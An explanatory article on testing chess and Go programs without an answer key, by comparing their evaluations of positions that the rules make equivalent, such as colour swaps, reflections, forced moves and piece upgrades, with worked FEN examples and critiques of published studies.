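# Consistency Testing of Game-Playing AI with Equivalent Positions

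## Testing a program without an answer key

Consistency testing with equivalent positions is a way to find errors in a game-playing program without knowing the right answers. The tester gives the program two positions that must have the same value under the rules of the game, such as a chess position and the same position with the colours exchanged, and compares the results. If the results differ by more than a small tolerance, at least one is wrong. The method comes from software testing, where its general form dates from 1998. Researchers began to apply it to the evaluations of strong chess programs in 2023, when those programs already played far better than any human who might have checked their evaluations.

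### What a chess program computes

A chess program, or engine, takes a position as input and returns a move and an evaluation, a number for how good the position is for one side. Stockfish, a free program that regularly wins the computer championships, gives evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A positive number favours White and a negative one Black (Martin, Khelladi and colleagues, 2025, *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*). An evaluation of 1.00 once meant an advantage worth about one pawn. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the developers have since tied the scale to results, so 1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning and 0.00 a nearly certain draw. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, uses an expected score from -1 (certain loss) through 0 (draw) to 1 (certain win), always for the player to move. With Black to move,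 a Stockfish evaluation of +0.40 therefore favours White, while a Leela expected score of 0.4 favours Black.

Both programs evaluate a position in two stages. A scoring function assigns a number to a single position without looking ahead. A search then tries sequences of moves, applies the scoring function to the resulting positions, and combines the scores. The search is necessary because the scoring function alone can rate a position highly even when the queen is about to be captured. The evaluation a user sees depends on both stages, so an error can come from either.

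Leela Chess Zero's scoring function is a neural network, and the project's *Alphazero Primer* describes its two main outputs. The policy gives each legal move a probability of being played. The value gives the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The simplest way to turn these into an expected score is to subtract the chance of a loss from the chance of a win, so 50% wins, 30% draws and 20% losses make 0.3.

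The search that uses this network is Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree in which each node is a position and each branch a legal move, with the current position at the root, and it enlarges the tree by repeating one cycle. Starting at the root, the search follows one move after another until it arrives at a position that it has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position (if the game is over there, the rules supply the result). The search then carries the value back along the path to the root, adding one to the visit count of each node and updating its average. On the way down it always follows the move with the largest value of

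v + c · p · √M / (1 + n)

where v is the average value found so far behind the move, for the player whose turn it is; p is the probability that the policy gave the move; n is the number of visits the move has had; M is the number of visits to the position before it; and c is a constant. Take c = 2 and a position with 100 visits. A move with an average of 0.10, a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits comes to 0.26. A move with an average of only 0.05, a probability of 0.2 and 9 visits comes to 0.45, so the next visit goes to the second move, about which the search has less information. When the allotted number of visits runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

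Stockfish uses alpha-beta search, a faster form of minimax. Minimax assumes that each side will choose its best move, and works backwards from the end of every line to find what the current player can guarantee. Alpha-beta search skips lines that cannot change the outcome. Suppose White already has a move that guarantees +0.30. If the search tries a second move and the first reply it tries for Black leads to -0.50, the second move is worth at most -0.50 to White, so the search can drop it without looking at Black's other replies. This saves the most work when the best moves come first, so Stockfish sorts the moves before searching them. It also searches repeatedly to greater depths, using each round to improve the order for the next. Depth is the nominal number of plies (moves by one player) that the search looks ahead. Some lines stop short of it and others run past it, because the search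 can drop quiet moves that come late in the order, examine others to a reduced depth, and extend lines that involve a check, according to *General terms*, a glossary on the Stockfish wiki. Martin and colleagues traced the program's source code and found that the order of the moves can also affect the evaluation itself.

For years, Stockfish scored positions with a formula that chess experts had written by hand. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced a small neural network as an alternative, and its developers removed the handwritten formula in version 16.1.

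### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. Some parts of a chess program have one. The rules determine which moves are legal, and programmers check this part with perft, a routine that counts every sequence of legal moves to a given depth. They then compare the total with a known figure, as the Chessprogramming wiki's *Perft* explains. From the starting position, the correct totals are 20 after one ply, 400 after two and 8,902 after three, and a program that reports any other total has a fault.

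Playing strength can also be measured by match results. In announcing Stockfish 19, the Stockfish team claimed that it gained up to 44 points over version 18 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, and won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. Such figures show that the new version wins more often, but they do not locate errors, because a program can misjudge a position badly and still win the game or the match. Developers also test programs on positions with known solutions, but someone must first find those solutions, and according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Testing*, programs that do well on such positions do not necessarily do well in matches.

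There is usually no oracle for evaluating an ordinary position. In *Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Méndez, Benito Parejo and Núñez García (2023) ask how a tester can claim that an evaluation is wrong if the program plays better than any potential tester. Grandmasters cannot act as the oracle, since they consult these programs to learn what a position is worth. A second program is a poor substitute because it may be weaker than the first, and its errors may not be independent of the first program's. The Stockfish team rescored the training positions for version 19's network with a strong Leela network, so agreement between Stockfish and Leela is weaker evidence than it looks.

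Chess has an answer key only for positions with few pieces. An endgame tablebase is a database of such positions, computed backwards from finished games, that gives the exact result of each under perfect play. The free Syzygy tablebases cover positions with up to seven pieces, including kings. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Overview*, a component of the program looks up positions from self-play games in these tablebases and corrects the results recorded in the training data where necessary. A tester can also check a program's evaluations directly against the tablebases, but a game begins with 32 pieces, and most of its difficult decisions come long before only seven remain. When Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) collected middle-game positions to test Leela in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, they required at least ten pieces, too many for the tablebases to cover.

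### Metamorphic testing

Testers of other kinds of software had faced the same problem long before. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed a way around it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998), a technical report of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They partly wanted to get more use out of test cases that a program had already passed. Testers normally set these aside, but the report argues that they can still help to find errors. In one example, a faulty program that looks up numbers in a sorted list correctly finds 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, but fails to find either of its neighbours, 18 and 40, when the tester looks them up next.

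Their example of a program with no practical oracle computes the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can tell by inspection whether a route is the shortest. But if every link runs in both directions, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. The tester runs the program once in each direction, and if the two distances differ, the program has a fault, even though the true distance remains unknown. A second check splits the reported route at a point along the way. The shortest distances for the two parts must add up to the original total. The report notes that swapping the ends is not a valid test when links run one way only. Similarly, changing a chess position is a valid test only if the rules treat the original and changed positions alike.

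In the standard terminology, the first query is the source input and the altered query is the follow-up input. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) calls the two together a metamorphic group. The rule that links their outputs is a metamorphic relation. A later review by Chen, Kuo and colleagues, also titled *Metamorphic Testing*, defines such relations as necessary properties of the function that the program is meant to compute. Because these properties are necessary, a program that breaks a relation must be incorrect somewhere, but a program that satisfies it may still be incorrect.

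### The P and Q rule

Fluri and colleagues gave this reasoning a general form for machine-learning models whose answers people cannot mark. Let f be the program, x₁, x₂, … some inputs and y₁, y₂, … the true answers to them, which exist although nobody knows them. The tester needs a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on answers, both simple enough for a human to check, with the property that

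if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(y₁, y₂, …) holds.

This is a claim about the game, and the tester has to establish it before running anything. The program is consistent with respect to P and Q if its outputs obey the same rule:

if P(x₁, x₂, …) holds, then Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …) holds.

Suppose that P holds for some inputs but the outputs break Q. If every output were correct, each f(xᵢ) would equal yᵢ and Q would hold, so at least one output is wrong. We can conclude this without knowing the true answers, but without them we cannot tell which outputs are wrong.

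A program can pass a consistency test and still be wrong. One that returned 0 for every chess position would satisfy any rule that required equal evaluations, but it would be useless. Fluri and colleagues point out that a single counterexample shows that a model is inconsistent, while proving that it obeys a rule on all possible inputs is hard for most rules of interest.

Q does not have to require equality. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. Because a team must get through the group stage to win, the model must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of doing so. This holds whether or not 50% was a sensible forecast.

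A pair of chess positions from Martin and colleagues illustrates the rule. The first comes from a game by the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. Stockfish 15, searching to a depth of 20 plies, evaluated it at +0.66, a slight advantage for White. They made the second position by a colour swap, which meant exchanging the colours of all the pieces, reflecting the board so that the pawns still advanced in the right direction, and giving the move to the other player. Every line of play in the first position has an exact counterpart in the second, so Black now has the prospects that White had before. P is the condition that x₂ is the colour swap of x₁, and Q is the condition that y₂ = -y₁, with both evaluations stated from White's side.

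Stockfish should therefore have returned -0.66 for the second position. It returned -2.17, which Martin and colleagues read as a decisive advantage for Black. From the same side's perspective, the two evaluations are 0.66 and 2.17, so the divergence, the absolute difference between them, is 1.51 pawns, or 151 centipawns. Subtracting the raw numbers would wrongly give 2.83 because it ignores the exchange of sides. A beginner who knows only how the pieces move can verify that the two positions are equivalent and conclude that at least one of the evaluations is inaccurate.

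"Inaccurate" here describes the output, which can be inaccurate even if the code contains no mistake. A search that stops at a finite depth produces estimates, and these can differ between equivalent positions even when the program works as its developers intended. Méndez and colleagues had presented the discrepancies in Stockfish as issues that their tests had identified, but Martin and colleagues call them a feature of its search. The rule alone can't be used to determine which description is right.

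### From legal moves to evaluations

The first metamorphic tests of chess programs had a narrower aim, which Martin and colleagues describe as detecting illegal moves. Aisha Liaqat and Muddassar Azam Sindhu published one in 2018. In *Metamorphic Testing of an Artificially Intelligent Chess Game*, Liaqat, Sindhu and Siddiqui (2020) planted faults in an open-source program and revealed 71% of them, in some situations catching errors that perft had missed. Testers already had an oracle for legality, so this work did not address the harder problem of testing without one.

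Two studies applied this method to chess programs in 2023. Méndez and colleagues, writing for software engineers, applied metamorphic relations to the evaluations of more than 40,000 positions and reported that Stockfish 15 deviated from every relation they tried. Fluri and colleagues wanted to know how people could check any model that surpasses them, and chose chess because its programs already do. They tested Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish and found evaluations that were usually consistent but, on rare occasions, far apart. Martin and colleagues then repeated the study by Méndez and colleagues with deeper searches and positions from real games, and found Stockfish considerably more consistent than the original study had suggested. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) applied the method to language models, using rotations and colour swaps to test whether a model's evaluation depends on the position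 or on the way the text encodes it.

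## Reflections, rotations and colour swaps: when two positions are equivalent

Testers usually use symmetry to show that two positions have the same value. They reflect or rotate the board, or swap the two players, and argue that the rules treat the new position exactly like the old one. In chess, whether this argument holds depends on the change made, whether the position contains pawns, and whether either player still has the right to castle.

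### What equivalence requires

Let T be a change to a position, such as reflecting the board. A position includes everything that affects the rest of the game, including rights and counters as well as the pieces. T is valid if it preserves the rest of the game. Every legal move m in a position p must have a counterpart T(m) that is legal in T(p), and T(p) must have no other legal moves. If m leads from p to q, T(m) must lead from T(p) to T(q). If the game is over in p, it must also be over in T(p), with the same result for the player to move.

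Equal values then follow by working backwards from the end of the game. Write V(p) for the value of p under perfect play, for the player to move. If the game is over, the rules supply V(p). Otherwise minimax gives it, with a change of sign because the opponent moves next:

V(p) = the largest value of -V(p after m) over all legal moves m.

The moves in T(p) correspond one to one with the moves in p, so if each pair of corresponding moves leads to positions of equal value, the formula gives V(T(p)) = V(p). The values agree at the end of the game, so they also agree one move before the end, two moves before, and so on back to p.

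A change that fails the condition may still happen to preserve the value. But the tester has no proof that it did, so a difference between the program's two evaluations does not show that either is wrong.

### The eight symmetries and the rules that break them

A square has eight symmetries: leaving it unchanged, three rotations, a left-right mirror, a top-bottom flip and a flip about each diagonal. None of them changes how rooks, bishops, queens and knights move, because the rules for these pieces don't depend on which way the board is turned or flipped. The colours of the squares don't affect which moves are legal.

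Two rules in the *Laws of Chess* of FIDE (2022), the international chess federation, depend on direction. A pawn advances only forwards, towards the rank where it promotes. In castling, the king moves two squares towards a rook, with both pieces starting on their original squares, and the rook then moves to the square the king crossed. The king starts on the e-file, and a board with eight files has no middle file, so castling also distinguishes left from right. Fluri and colleagues note that the orientation of the board matters only because of these two rules.

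The table shows what each change does to a white king on e1 and a white pawn on e2. Its last column gives the relation that must hold between evaluations stated from White's side. An evaluation stated for the player to move, such as Leela's, must stay the same in every row.

| Change | The king and pawn go to | Valid with pawns? | Valid with castling rights? | White-side evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
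| Left-right mirror | d1, d2 | Yes | No | Same |
| Top-bottom flip | e8, e7 | No | No | Same |
| Rotation by 180° | d8, d7 | No | No | Same |
| Rotation by 90° clockwise | a4, b4 | No | No | Same |
| Rotation by 270° clockwise | h5, g5 | No | No | Same |
| Flip about the a1-h8 diagonal | a5, b5 | No | No | Same |
| Flip about the a8-h1 diagonal | h4, g4 | No | No | Same |
| Colour swap with ranks reflected | e8, e7 (now black) | Yes | Yes | Sign reversed |
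| Colour swap with 180° rotation | d8, d7 (now black) | Yes | No | Sign reversed |
| Colour swap, pieces left in place | e1, e2 (now black) | No | No | Sign reversed |

The left-right mirror leaves every piece on its own rank, so pawns keep their direction and their distance from promotion. The top-bottom flip and the half-turn reverse that direction. Quarter-turns and diagonal flips turn files into ranks, so a pawn's advance would have to become a sideways step. For example, under a 90° clockwise rotation, e2 to e3 becomes b4 to c4. A position fails the castling condition if a player still has the right to castle, even if a bishop currently blocks the king's path, because the bishop may move away later.

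Swapping the colours and reflecting the ranks always produces an equivalent position, because the reflection reverses the direction in which the pawns move and the colour swap restores it. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Color Flipping*, the tester must exchange the castling rights as well as the pieces and the side to move, and must move any en passant square from the third rank to the sixth or vice versa.

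The other conditions greatly restrict which positions a tester can use. Pawnless positions are rare in master games, so Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 artificial ones for their rotations and reflections, but they could apply the colour swap to any position from a real game. Outside testing, pawnless endgame tablebases also use these symmetries to confine the white king to ten of the 64 squares, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Vertical Flipping*.

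Chess programmers used these transformations for debugging well before researchers did. In *Position flipping*, a thread on the TalkChess forum, one programmer describes a debugging version of his program that checks the colour swap at every evaluation, and the left-right mirror when castling is no longer available. Another contributor found three more bugs in his evaluation function after flipping 17,000 positions. The Stockfish developer Marco Costalba was less impressed and had not needed the function in years.

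### One position and its transformations

Programs exchange positions in FEN (Forsyth-Edwards Notation), which describes a position in one line of six fields. Take `4k3/8/8/8/8/8/4P3/4K2R w K - 0 1`.

The first field lists the ranks from the eighth down to the first, separated by slashes, and each rank is read from the a-file to the h-file. Uppercase letters are white pieces, lowercase letters are black pieces, and a digit counts consecutive empty squares. So `4k3` means four empty squares, the black king on e8 and three more empty squares. White has a pawn on e2, a king on e1 and a rook on h1. The `w` means White is to move, and the `K` means White may still castle kingside. A `Q` would mean queenside, and lowercase letters would give Black's rights. The dash means there is no en passant square. The `0` is the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move, and the `1` is the number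 of the current move.

White has 16 legal moves here: four steps with the king, castling, two pawn moves and nine rook moves.

The colour swap is `4k2r/4p3/8/8/8/8/8/4K3 b k - 0 1`. The white pieces on the first and second ranks have become black pieces on the eighth and seventh, Black is to move, and the castling right `K` has become `k`. Black has 16 legal moves, each corresponding to one of White's in the original position.

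The left-right mirror is `3k4/8/8/8/8/8/3P4/R2K4 w - - 0 1`. When White castles in the original, the king goes from e1 to g1 and the rook from h1 to f1. The mirrored move would take the king from d1 to b1 and the rook from a1 to c1, but chess has no such move. So the tester has to drop the castling right, which leaves White with 15 legal moves. Writing `Q` instead does not help. The *Core* documentation of python-chess, a widely used Python library, includes an error status for such invalid castling rights.

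A rotation by 180° gives `R2K4/3P4/8/8/8/8/8/3k4 w - - 0 1`. The white pawn stands on d7, one step from promotion, but the king on d8 blocks it. In the original, the pawn needed at least five moves to promote. White has 13 legal moves in the rotated position.

The side with the rook wins all four of these positions under perfect play, so a program that returned only exact results would pass on every pair. But a program that scores positions in units of pawns might prefer a pawn on d7 to one on e2, and it would be wrong to count that preference as an error.

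Counting move sequences with perft is a quick way to catch invalid pairs. Equivalent positions must have the same total at every depth, so different totals show that the moves do not correspond. Equal totals to a depth of a few plies do not prove equivalence, because perft counts moves and does not check game results.

### Changing only the side to move

Changing the side to move from `w` to `b` while leaving the pieces where they are does not usually produce an equivalent position. It gives Black an extra move, or tempo, which is worth something in most positions. For example, Black might use it to rescue an undefended queen that White was about to capture.

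In chess, zugzwang is a situation in which having to move is a disadvantage. In `8/4k3/8/4K3/4P3/8/8/8 w - - 0 1`, the white king on e5 blocks its own pawn on e4, so White has to move the king. The black king can then stay in front of it, and the game is a draw. If Black moves first, the black king must step aside or back, the white king advances, and the pawn eventually promotes. Under perfect play, White's expected score is 0 with White to move and 1 with Black to move. A tester who required the two scores to be equal would report a divergence of 1 even for a perfect program.

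In the special case where White's pieces mirror Black's exactly and both sides have the same castling rights, the colour swap gives the same arrangement with the other player to move, as the Chessprogramming wiki points out. For example, the openings 1.e4 e5 and 1.e3 e5 2.e4 put the same pieces on the same squares, but White is to move after the first and Black after the second, because White took two moves to get the pawn to e4. This is a valid pair, but the evaluations from White's side must be negatives of each other. If having the move makes the first position worth +0.30 to White, the second must be worth -0.30. A test should therefore not require the two evaluations to be equal unless both are zero.

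### En passant, move clocks and repetition

The remaining FEN fields also affect the value, and each needs its own treatment.

When a pawn advances two squares, an enemy pawn can capture it as though it had advanced one, but only on the next move. FEN records the square that the pawn passed over. In `4k3/8/8/8/3pP3/8/8/4K3 b - e3 0 1`, White has just played the pawn from e2 to e4, and the black pawn on d4 may capture it by moving to e3. The colour swap must change `e3` to `e6`, and the left-right mirror must change it to `d3`. If the tester mirrors the pieces but leaves `e3` alone, the field will hold a square that no white pawn has crossed, and Black can't make the capture.

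Programs also differ in when they fill in this field. By default, python-chess writes the square only if an en passant capture is legal, while the strict FEN specification requires it after every two-square pawn advance. A chess program should evaluate both versions the same way, but a language model takes the text itself as input, so mixing the conventions adds a difference between the test inputs beyond the geometric change.

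The half-move clock matters because a player may claim a draw after 100 plies without a capture or pawn move, and the game ends automatically after 150. Suppose White can force checkmate in 20 moves without a capture or pawn move. White wins if the clock stands at 0, but if it stands at 90, Black can claim a draw long before the mate. The tester must therefore copy the clock unchanged, whereas the move number has no effect on the result.

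Repetition is harder to handle because FEN does not record earlier positions. A player may claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time, so a position's value can depend on those before it. A tester can either start the program with an empty history for both positions or replay the game with every move transformed. A routine posted in *Position flipping* replays the moves this way after exchanging the castling rights and moving the en passant square. The replay need only begin after the last irreversible move, such as a capture, a pawn move or the loss of a castling right, since no earlier position can occur again. Starting there also helps with the left-right mirror because it skips any earlier castling move, which has no mirrored counterpart.

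Software can silently introduce a mismatch in move history. The python-chess function that transforms a board returns a copy without the list of past moves. If a tester takes the source position from a game with its history attached and creates the follow-up position with this function, the program has a record of earlier repetitions for the source but not for the follow-up.

### When the tester makes the mistake

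A pair of positions that is not equivalent produces false evidence that looks the same as a real failure. In `k7/8/8/8/8/8/P7/7K w - - 0 1`, White has a king on h1 and a pawn on a2, and the black king is in the corner in front of the pawn. White cannot force it out, so the position is a draw. Suppose a tester swaps the colours and the side to move but forgets to reflect the ranks. This gives `K7/8/8/8/8/8/p7/7k b - - 0 1`, in which a black pawn on a2 promotes on the next move and Black wins. A perfect program gives White an expected score of 0 in the first position and -1 in the second. The test requires 0 in both, so it reports a divergence of 1, caused entirely by the tester's mistake.

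*Beyond Accuracy*, the study of language models, does not mention reflecting the ranks in its written method. It describes a colour swap that exchanges the pieces, the side to move and the castling rights, and leaves the en passant field unchanged. Its test positions come from random legal moves played from the starting position and usually still have pawns, so the swap as described would often be invalid. However, the paper gives an example in which Stockfish evaluates a middle-game position at +25 centipawns and its colour swap at -25. Such exact agreement would be an odd coincidence without the reflection, so the researchers' code may have reflected the ranks even though their description does not. The paper links to no code that could settle this.

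The paper's left-right mirror has a clearer defect. The procedure swaps kingside and queenside castling rights, leaves the en passant square unchanged, and relocates kings and rooks "consistently with castling rights". If the king goes to d1, its mirror square, the swapped rights are invalid. Putting it back on e1 makes the rights valid, but the position is no longer a mirror image, because the king is then four files from the rook on a1 instead of three. For a position in which White has already castled kingside, the paper says the mirror must correspond to queenside castling. But reflection moves a king on g1 and a rook on f1 to b1 and c1, while queenside castling puts them on c1 and d1. Plain reflection would have been valid in that case if Black also had no castling rights.

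The paper warns that testers may wrongly blame the model if a position has incorrect castling rights or a king one file out of place. To guard against this, it uses Stockfish to check that the two positions receive nearly the same evaluation. The check is unreliable because positions that aren't equivalent can have similar evaluations, and Stockfish can evaluate equivalent positions differently. The check would have rejected the pair from Carlsen's game, although that colour swap was sound.

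The paper also has a problem with signs. It requires evaluations from White's side and correctly states that a colour swap should reverse them. Yet its general definition of a consistency error is a difference of more than 300 centipawns between the two evaluations, with no stated correction for the reversal. A model that answered +200 and -200 would fail with a difference of 400, even though its answers were perfectly consistent. In one published example, White can capture Black's queen, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gives +8,500 before the swap and -30,000 after it. The paper counts this as a gap of 38,500 and a change from victory to defeat. If both numbers are from White's side, as the protocol requires, the model favoured the player about to win the queen both times, and the divergence is 21,500, which is still a very large violation.

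These objections apply to some of the study's tests more than others. The rotation test, on which GPT-5.1 had by far its largest differences, uses boards without pawns. The text does not exclude castling rights on these boards, but the 60 to 150 random moves that produced the boards probably removed those rights.

### Other games

Unlike the rules of chess, the rules of Go treat every direction alike, so all eight symmetries are valid in any position. A colour swap needs no reflection, but the tester must transfer komi, the points that White receives as compensation for moving second, to Black. Suppose Black is 5 points ahead on the board and komi is 7.5, so White wins by 2.5. After the swap, White is 5 points ahead on the board, and Black must receive the 7.5 points to win by 2.5. If komi stays with White, White wins by 12.5, an error of 15 points. Prisoners must also change hands when they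 count towards the score. As with repetition in chess, earlier positions matter under the ko rule, which forbids a player to recreate an earlier position. The tester has to transform the forbidden point along with the stones, or the whole history under versions of the rule that forbid any earlier position.

Shogi, or Japanese chess, has pieces that move forwards but no castling, and its king starts on the central file of nine. The Chessprogramming wiki notes that swapping the colours and rotating the board by 180° therefore preserves all the playing options in shogi, whereas in chess the same change moves the king from e1 to d8.

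Othello has 16 symmetries. In a reply to Whittington's forum thread *Symmetry for 8x8 board games* (2025), Richard Delorme, who wrote the Othello program Edax, obtains them by combining the eight symmetries of the board with an exchange of colours. Whittington had counted about 14 million different positions within ten plies of the start, and adding every reflection and rotation brought the total to nearly 28 million. Another contributor explained that the total roughly doubled because only four of the eight board symmetries leave the starting position unchanged. The other four exchange the colours of the four central discs, which gives a start that the official rules do not use. Most positions reached from that start can never arise in an official game. They are still equivalent to their originals, because the rules of play do not depend on how a position arose, but a program trained only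 on official games may never have seen anything like them.

In Connect Four, discs fall to the bottom of a column, so the left-right reflection is the only board symmetry. Players can also exchange colours, since both have the same goal. In Hex, colours can't be exchanged on their own, because each player tries to connect a different pair of opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. A half-turn is always valid because it keeps each pair of sides in place, but a reflection about either diagonal exchanges the pairs and so also requires a colour swap. If the game uses the rule that lets the second player take over the first player's opening move, the tester must also record whether that choice is still open.

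## Forced moves, recommended moves and other related positions

Besides symmetric versions of a position, consistency tests can compare positions that the rules connect because one follows another in play, or positions that differ by a single piece. These comparisons still work when there are pawns or castling rights, which break most symmetries. They also catch errors that symmetry tests can miss. For example, a program that turned every pawnless position to a standard orientation before evaluating it would automatically pass all the rotation and reflection tests, but doing so would not help it pass these other tests.

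### Forced moves

If a player has only one legal move, there is no decision to make, so the position is worth the same before and after the move. In the minimax formula, the largest value is taken over a single move, which leaves

V(p) = -V(q),

where q is the position after the move and each value is for the player to move. Evaluations stated from White's side must simply be equal.

In `4k3/8/8/8/8/8/P7/K3r3 w - - 0 1`, the black rook on e1 checks the white king on a1 and also attacks b1. White's own pawn occupies a2 and nothing can block the check, so the king must go to b2, giving `4k3/8/8/8/8/8/PK6/4r3 b - - 1 1`. If a program returns an expected score for the side to move of -0.90 before the move and 0.60 after it, the second should have been 0.90. From White's side, the two evaluations are -0.90 and -0.60, a divergence of 0.30.

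The tester should reach the second position by playing the move rather than entering a new FEN, so that the program keeps its record of earlier positions. The tester should also leave out positions in which the player can claim a draw, because the player then has an alternative to the only legal move.

A forced-move divergence can arise even when both searches examine the same tree. Fluri and colleagues define Leela's evaluation of a position as the average value the search found after its best move. Before a forced move, that average includes every reply the search tried, including poor ones. After the move, it includes only the best reply. Suppose the search makes 300 visits to a reply that averages 0.50 for the opponent and 100 visits to replies that average 0.10. The evaluation is then about -0.40 for the player making the forced move, and 0.50 for the opponent after it, so the divergence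 is about 0.10. At least one of these evaluations is still inaccurate, but the cause is the way the search averages its results. Larger divergences need another explanation, and Fluri and colleagues show a position in which Leela's winning probability changes drastically after the only possible move.

### Recommended moves

Few positions have only one legal move. In other positions, the tester can let the program choose a move, play it, and compare the program's evaluations before and after the move. If the chosen move is the best one, the minimax formula again gives V(p) = -V(q).

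A violation means that the first evaluation, the chosen move or the second evaluation is wrong, and possibly more than one of them. The direction of the change helps show which. No legal move can improve a position's true value for the player who makes it, so if the evaluation rises for that player, at least one evaluation must be wrong. If it falls, the move itself may be the mistake. In a position that Fluri and colleagues took from a master-level game, Leela recommended Re8 for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, because Re8 was a blunder that gave White a chance to force checkmate.

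However, this reasoning assumes values under perfect play, which can only be -1, 0 or 1. A program's evaluation also reflects uncertainty about the result, and that uncertainty shrinks as the game goes on. Suppose White has an expected score of 0.30 with 70 plies left and wins. The evaluation has to rise by 0.70 over those 70 plies, an average of 0.01 per ply, even if nothing goes wrong. Fluri and colleagues put the effect on the order of 1/N, where N is the number of plies until the end of the game, and they do not count such small differences as failures. With only seven plies left, the same rise would average 0.10 per ply. A fixed threshold is therefore more likely to flag these normal changes as failures near the end of a game than in the middle.

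The recommended-move relation holds exactly only if the evaluation assumes perfect play, not if it predicts results between players who make mistakes. Suppose White finds the best move, worth 0.50, four times in five, and otherwise plays a move worth 0. White's expected score is 0.40 before moving and 0.50 after playing the best move, although the program has made no error. The forced-move relation holds exactly for both kinds of evaluation, because White is certain to play a forced move.

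The second search also starts one ply later, so a 20-ply search after the move reaches 21 plies beyond the original position. The tester can compensate by searching the second position to 19 plies, which also works for forced moves. There is no simple correction when the number of nodes is fixed. If 250 of Leela's 400 visits went to the recommended move, a new 400-node search after that move explores it more thoroughly. A difference between the two evaluations may then show only that more search improved the evaluation.

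### Comparing evaluations instead of moves

Although moves decide the game, checking whether a program chooses corresponding moves in equivalent positions is a poor test of consistency, because it can flag trivial differences in evaluation and miss large ones. Suppose a program evaluates two moves at 0.301 and 0.300 in one position, and at 0.299 and 0.300 in its colour swap. Its choice changes, although no evaluation has changed by more than 0.002 and both moves may be equally good. If it instead evaluates the moves at 0.90 and 0.80 in the first position and at -0.80 and -0.90 in the second, it chooses the same move both times, even though its evaluation has gone from nearly winning to nearly lost.

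A test that compares moves therefore has to measure how much worse one chosen move is than the other. This requires a reliable evaluation of each move, which the tester usually lacks.

### Replacing a piece with a stronger one

Méndez and colleagues also tested a relation they called "better", in which replacing one of a player's pieces with a stronger one, such as a rook with a queen, must not lower the evaluation for that player. The relation is an inequality, so it does not specify how much the evaluation should rise. Martin and colleagues explain that the replacement can only improve the position because a queen has more moves than a rook or bishop.

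This is nearly always true, but a position from 1895 is an exception. *LintonSummerEndgames (Paul McMahon)*, a study on the chess site Lichess (pandaTT, 2023), gives the starting position as `8/8/1KP5/3r4/8/8/8/k7 w - - 0 1`. White has a king and a pawn about to promote, against a king and rook. According to Chess Scotland's *Fernando Saavedra*, a Glasgow newspaper column first presented the position as a draw. If White promotes to a queen after 1.c7 Rd6+ 2.Kb5 Rd5+ 3.Kb4 Rd4+ 4.Kb3 Rd3+ 5.Kc2 Rd4, Black replies 6...Rc4+. White has to capture the rook to avoid losing the queen, but the capture is stalemate because Black is not in check and has no legal move. Saavedra, a member of the Glasgow Chess Club, pointed out that White wins by promoting to a rook instead.

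The two promotions produce these positions, which differ only in the piece on c8:

- with a rook, `2R5/8/8/8/3r4/8/2K5/k7 b - - 0 6`, which White wins
- with a queen, `2Q5/8/8/8/3r4/8/2K5/k7 b - - 0 6`, which is a draw

White's expected score is 1 with the rook and 0 with the queen, so a perfect program violates the relation. The argument about extra moves fails because it considers only White's options. A queen that captures on c4 leaves Black without a legal move because it controls a2, the last square available to the black king. A rook on c4 does not control a2, so the king can still move there.

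Replacing a bishop with a queen or rook can also fail because of stalemate. Winter's *Underpromotion in Chess* discusses a position in which Black wins only by promoting to a bishop. If Black promotes to a queen or rook, it later has to capture White's new queen on g8, which stalemates White. A bishop capturing on the same square lets the white king move to a8. The position was labelled with two players' names and the year 1927, but Winter found that this promotion had not occurred in a genuine game.

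Such exceptions are rare, but because they exist, a violation of the better-piece relation doesn't by itself prove an error. An endgame tablebase can settle cases like Saavedra's, which has only four pieces. The tester also has to discard illegal positions. For example, a position is illegal if it is White's turn and the new white queen attacks the black king, because Black would have had to leave the king in check on the previous move.

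The relation also misses most errors. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine pawns and a rook five. If the correct evaluations are 0.50 with the rook and 4.50 with the queen, a program could return 3.00 for the first position, an error of 2.5 pawns, and still pass. Martin and colleagues found very few violations of this relation and judged it the least effective of those they reproduced.

### Added stones in Go

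*Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested Go programs by adding one or two stones that should make no difference to the game. In one position, KataGo, a strong open-source program, correctly chose to play Black at E1, which captures a large white group. After the researchers added stones at B19 and P1, both far from the fight, KataGo instead played at E11 to save four black stones, which amateur players could see was a mistake.

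The rules of Go do not guarantee that an added stone is harmless, so the researchers used KataGo's largest network, with 800 simulations per position, to check whether positions were equivalent. A simulation is one cycle of Monte Carlo tree search. KataGo gives a win rate from 0 to 1 for the player to move. On this scale, a difference of 0.5 equals a difference of 1 in expected score. The researchers accepted a pair as equivalent if the same player was to move and KataGo's win rates differed by at most 0.1. When they added two stones, each stone also had to be worth no more than a pass, within the same tolerance. They placed stones only inside territory that one of the players already controlled.

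The judge could make a mistake in the altered position. To reduce this risk, the researchers also had it evaluate the altered position after the move it had preferred in the original, and kept whichever result was better for the player to move. If the added stones still caused the judge to make a mistake, it would usually reject a sound pair, and the test would miss an error. Accepting stones that change the result is more damaging, because a correct program would then appear to fail.

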